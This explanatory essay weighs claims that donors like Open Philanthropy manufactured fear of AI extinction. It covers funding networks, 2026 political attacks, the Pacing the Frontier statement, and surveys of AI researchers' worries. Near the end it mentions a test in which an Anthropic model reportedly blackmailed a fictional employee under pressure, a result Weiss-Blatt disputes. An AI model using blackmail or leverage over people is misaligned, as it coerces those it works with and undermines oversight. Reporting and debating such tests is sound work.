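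Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the Free Democrats, a pro-market liberal party, gives much the same history as Weiss-Blatt in *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Follow the Money". It says the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically", names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and calls SB 1047 perhaps the best example of their influence. The names and the bill were public knowledge, so the foundation didn't necessarily take its account from her.

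The foundation's conclusion differs from Sacks's. It complains that talk of extinction distracts people from biased algorithms, threats to privacy and the power of technology companies, and it also worries about the rush to build powerful AI before China does. It wants more openness about who funds research on existential risk and who advises politicians. That request follows from the funding records. The complaint about distraction has less support, because the experiment that Neuroscience News describes found little sign that stories about catastrophe distract people from present harms.

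Weiss-Blatt also defended her analysis on Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America, where she discussed the supposed panic campaign with Keen and the technology commentator Keith Teare. Teare took her findings seriously and devoted an issue of his newsletter to them. Keen was more doubtful. He said Silicon Valley was fond of conspiracy theories, especially about itself, but admitted that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd". His summary named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as one of the people driving the campaign. Sutskever is not one of the donors in her funding argument, so listeners would have heard a looser claim than her grant records support.

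### The attacks of 2026

Sacks continued on this theme in January 2026, warning that pessimism could make the United States lose its AI race with China (Fortune, 2026). By April he had left the White House and started a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Other super PACs, with money from Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry, were also calling the AI safety community "doomers". Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarized the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

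In September, the extinction argument reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. This complicates the earlier finding that such warnings fail to move people. Reading a frightening post is very different from joining a campaign, but a warning from someone who had built these systems evidently held people's attention in a way that test messages had not.

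Conservative writers suspected that the alarm over Coxon's post was orchestrated. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, a column for the right-wing site PJ Media, pointed to how fast the post spread and how quickly politicians responded. She compared the alarm to those over climate change and COVID, which she also considered orchestrated. Speed is poor evidence of planning, because a shocking post from an insider can spread just as fast without it.

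By then the administration regularly made this charge. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting "doom", while critics called the attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern. In October a conservative student newspaper, The Stanford Review, took up the argument. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" through political committees, charities, research groups and campaigners to win public support for a government-enforced slowdown. We would expect groups that want a slowdown to plan how to win support for one. To show that they manufactured the public's fear, a critic would also need evidence that people would have trusted AI without them.

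## Replies from the AI safety community and the points in dispute

Few people in the AI safety community have answered Weiss-Blatt's map directly. The clearest replies, in the Fortune article about Sacks's post, responded to Sacks as much as to her. On the community's own forums, a reader joked under *Map of AI Safety v2* that Weiss-Blatt was a fan of that map, but didn't dispute anything she had written. Another Fortune article (2026) quoted both Weiss-Blatt and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, but it was about activists' rhetoric after an attack on Altman's home. Most of the case against her argument has to come from people who were writing about something else.

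### The direct replies

A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy rejected the idea that the organization spread science-fiction gloom. The spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Open Philanthropy, the spokesperson said, supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. In the published remarks, the spokesperson did not dispute Weiss-Blatt's list of grants or her claim that Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

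The statement is milder than what some of the staff believe. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, has written that his own view since 2010 has roughly been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses most of their power. He stressed that he was not speaking for the organization, and that he becomes more agnostic when he takes other people's judgments into account.

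Adelstein, the student blogger who disagreed with Sacks about public opinion, also objected to Weiss-Blatt's picture of the network, calling the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". Her map includes hundreds of separate entities, from university labs to blogs, and Roytburg pointed out that they may use similar language without coordinating. Adelstein also defended longtermism, the idea that preventing future catastrophes should be a priority, as a practical way to rank dangers. He offered no evidence about how donors and grantees deal with one another, so his claim that the network is fragmented still needs testing.

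In a late 2024 post, Muehlhauser clarified what Open Philanthropy funds. He was correcting misconceptions among rationalists and effective altruists, not answering Weiss-Blatt. He explained that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. His team recommended such projects to other donors, and he said it lacked promising proposals, not money. He also said the staff often disagreed about grants and had never decided them by majority vote.

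### Does shared funding show coordination?

Weiss-Blatt has good evidence that money ties many of these groups together. The Future of Life Institute's grant to Harris's center, for example, was partly for "messaging cohesion". Some groups also share senior people. In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, tried to list every organization in the field and estimate its staff and spending. The contractor found one man in senior positions at four of them. He had funded safety groups for years, and other frequent funders had also become leaders or advisers of groups they supported. The contractor saw nothing improper in this, but a funder who helps run a group has more say over its plans than one who only gives money.

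The contractor's work also gives reasons to be careful with a count of "hundreds of organizations", which can make the field look bigger than it is and its active members more separate than they are. A person with four jobs can appear four times in a headcount. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups, so an analyst could easily count the same work twice. Many websites were weekend projects with a mission statement and no later activity.

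Donors can also produce agreement without giving orders. One critic who replied to Muehlhauser's clarification accepted that Open Philanthropy's staff would work with people who criticized them, but guessed that publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures could hurt a group's chances of a grant. The critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Even if the guess about grants is wrong, a group with only one likely funder has reason to be cautious.

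On the other side are the field's many public quarrels. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes several of them:

- According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders started their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out illegal protests.
- A Stop AI protester climbed on stage at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's conference, and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer.
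- ControlAI, in explaining its plan for influencing institutions, spent more than 500 words criticizing Open Philanthropy.

These quarrels are weaker evidence than they seem, because Stop AI has no donors to offend and any group that Open Philanthropy doesn't fund can attack it freely.

Criticism from people who do take the money is more useful. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that the community is now distrusted on all sides because of its habit of working in private. The article cites a survey in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's biggest mistakes, and being too insular was among the most common answers. It also describes a dispute over tactics between two people who both want AI regulation. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, wants to recruit worried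 parents and opponents of data centers. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would lose sight of existential risk and waste the experts' credibility.

The AI safety community is more deeply divided over AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has criticized effective altruists for supplying two of the leading AI companies with early money and staff, which he thinks made the danger worse. Others replied that the ties were even closer, since Open Philanthropy's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. Such criticism of the community's own donors suggests that its members aren't following a common script.

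Some opponents of the AI safety community have trouble finding a shared message in it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) try to rebut the people who say their AI company, Mechanize, will destroy the world, and complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". Donors affect which groups survive and grow, and some have paid for a more consistent message. But Weiss-Blatt has not shown that donors direct what those listed in the hundreds of entries on her map say or do.

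### Is concern about extinction donor-made?

The field's early history partly supports both sides. Campos and Schiff show that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about AI before Open Philanthropy existed, but both men also needed private donors to keep their institutes open. A better test of the money's influence is whether people who never depended on it came to share the worry.

Hinton is the best example of independence. He made his name with research on neural networks and worked at Google until 2023. Axios reports that he has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. That estimate is a personal judgment, and nobody can measure the true probability, but he didn't need a grant to reach it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, is a less convincing example because his nonprofit, LawZero, has taken money from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life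 Institute. He was already one of the most eminent scientists in the field, but a skeptic could fairly leave him out.

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Its 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that progress. They wanted the option to slow down, whereas ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down the AI race* (2026) described a call for an actual slowdown. The joint statement never mentions extinction. Some signatories were blunter in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI,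 who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their companies pay their salaries, not philanthropists. But they are not complete outsiders to the network. Effective altruism supplied much of the early talent in AI safety research, according to Transformer, and some of those researchers now work at the companies.

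They may also have commercial motives. Weiss-Blatt had suspected since 2023 that executives used apocalyptic talk to sell products. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, drew the same suspicion in September 2026 after he put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public weeks later, and Axios reported that people widely took his post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Marketing explains *Pacing the Frontier* less well, since its signatories work for competing companies and were asking for tools that could hold back their own employers.

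Stop AI is another counterexample, since Weiss-Blatt herself describes it as having no billionaire donors. One founder, Guido Reichstadter, had been a jeweler for 20 years and had protested over climate change and abortion rights. The other, Sam Kirchner, had been a DoorDash driver and an electrical technician, and he named extinction as the group's primary concern. Grant money didn't draw either of them to the cause. They may still have picked up the idea from writers and institutes that the donors supported, and Stop AI explained its blockade of OpenAI on LessWrong. The group is also tiny, so it is evidence that people can believe in AI extinction risk without being paid, but not of how many do.

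### What worries AI researchers most

The best evidence that extinction is a minority concern among AI researchers comes from a University College London (UCL) survey, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team sent the survey to 99,516 authors of AI papers, chosen at random from a larger list, in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 replies by hand.

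| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, which supports Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the press presents a minority's main fear as the whole profession's. Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

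The question asked for a single greatest worry, which limits what anyone can conclude about extinction. A researcher who saw a 10 percent chance of extinction could still have answered "misinformation", which is already a problem. The survey also counted extinction separately from "alignment and control", the worry that AI will not share human values or stay under human control, which is how most extinction scenarios begin. For this reason Karanam, the survey's main coder, warned in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story". A reply could go into as many as three categories, so the combined share for extinction and "alignment and control" is at most 7.4 percent, about the same as for jobs.

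About 5 percent of survey respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.

In 2023, AI Impacts had instead asked 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as if they could predict the future, and note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. TIME's profile of Katja Grace, who led the survey, emphasizes that respondents agreed on the need to prioritize safety research. The two results are compatible, because people can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

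The UCL survey also has weaknesses. Only 7.6 percent of those invited responded, and the questions were in English. O'Donovan and colleagues expected people interested in such questions to be more likely to answer. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that the fieldwork predated reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Opinions may have changed considerably in the two years before *Pacing the Frontier*.

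This doesn't settle where the concern came from. Karanam found that existential risk was as common a worry in universities as in industry. She concluded that its language had spread beyond "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into more mainstream thinking. The donors probably helped the concern spread, but their money is a poor explanation for Hinton's change of mind or for a petition by more than a thousand company employees, who could see for themselves how fast the systems were improving.

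### Does the source of money affect whether the warnings are true?

In another reply to Weiss-Blatt, Adelstein told Roytburg that wealthy people's belief in a serious risk was no reason to dismiss it. He was describing the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim's truth by its source. An oil company has an obvious motive to pay for a study of pollution from coal, but the study's measurements may still be right. Likewise, whether advanced AI could escape human control depends on how the systems work and what people do with them, not on Moskovitz's wealth.

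Weiss-Blatt tells journalists to ask who funds a warning, which would be a fallacy only if she concluded from the answer that the warning was false. Her review of *The AI Doc* contains both weak and strong arguments. She introduces Yudkowsky as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction, which doesn't address anything he has said about AI. But she also disputes the film's claim that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. By her account, the researchers put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. This criticism deserves an answer no matter who paid for the experiment or the film.

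Funding matters more when people can't check the arguments and have to rely on experts. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn of catastrophe if the danger is real than if it isn't. Ten independent warnings would then multiply the odds that the danger is real by 2^10, or about 1,000. But if a donor searched for ten people who already held the view and paid them to publicize it, the public would hear ten warnings whether or not the danger was real, so the warnings would provide almost no evidence. Real cases fall in between, so it is worth establishing how independent Hinton and Meta's scientists are.

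Funding also matters for press coverage, because a grant can pay for the time and publicity that put one expert on television rather than another. Voters have a separate reason to know who pays for lobbying, since the people who write the rules may benefit from them. Some insiders understand why outsiders are suspicious. In a survey cited by Transformer, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that stated motives are hard to trust "when they tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking".

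The same questions apply to those who say the danger is exaggerated. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI rules, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims a total of $140 million, according to Transformer. Its backers are venture capitalists and AI executives. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm is a backer, has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risk as "propaganda" fueled by "unaccountable dark money". Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and Mechanize's founders have a financial interest in their company. O'Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake, and all of these people and groups have one.

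Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu may likewise be right that the arguments for doom are impossible to test, even though their business would benefit if people believed this. Investors usually expect a return, whereas philanthropists give their money away. But Moskovitz and Tallinn have done both, funding warnings about AI and investing in one of the companies building it.
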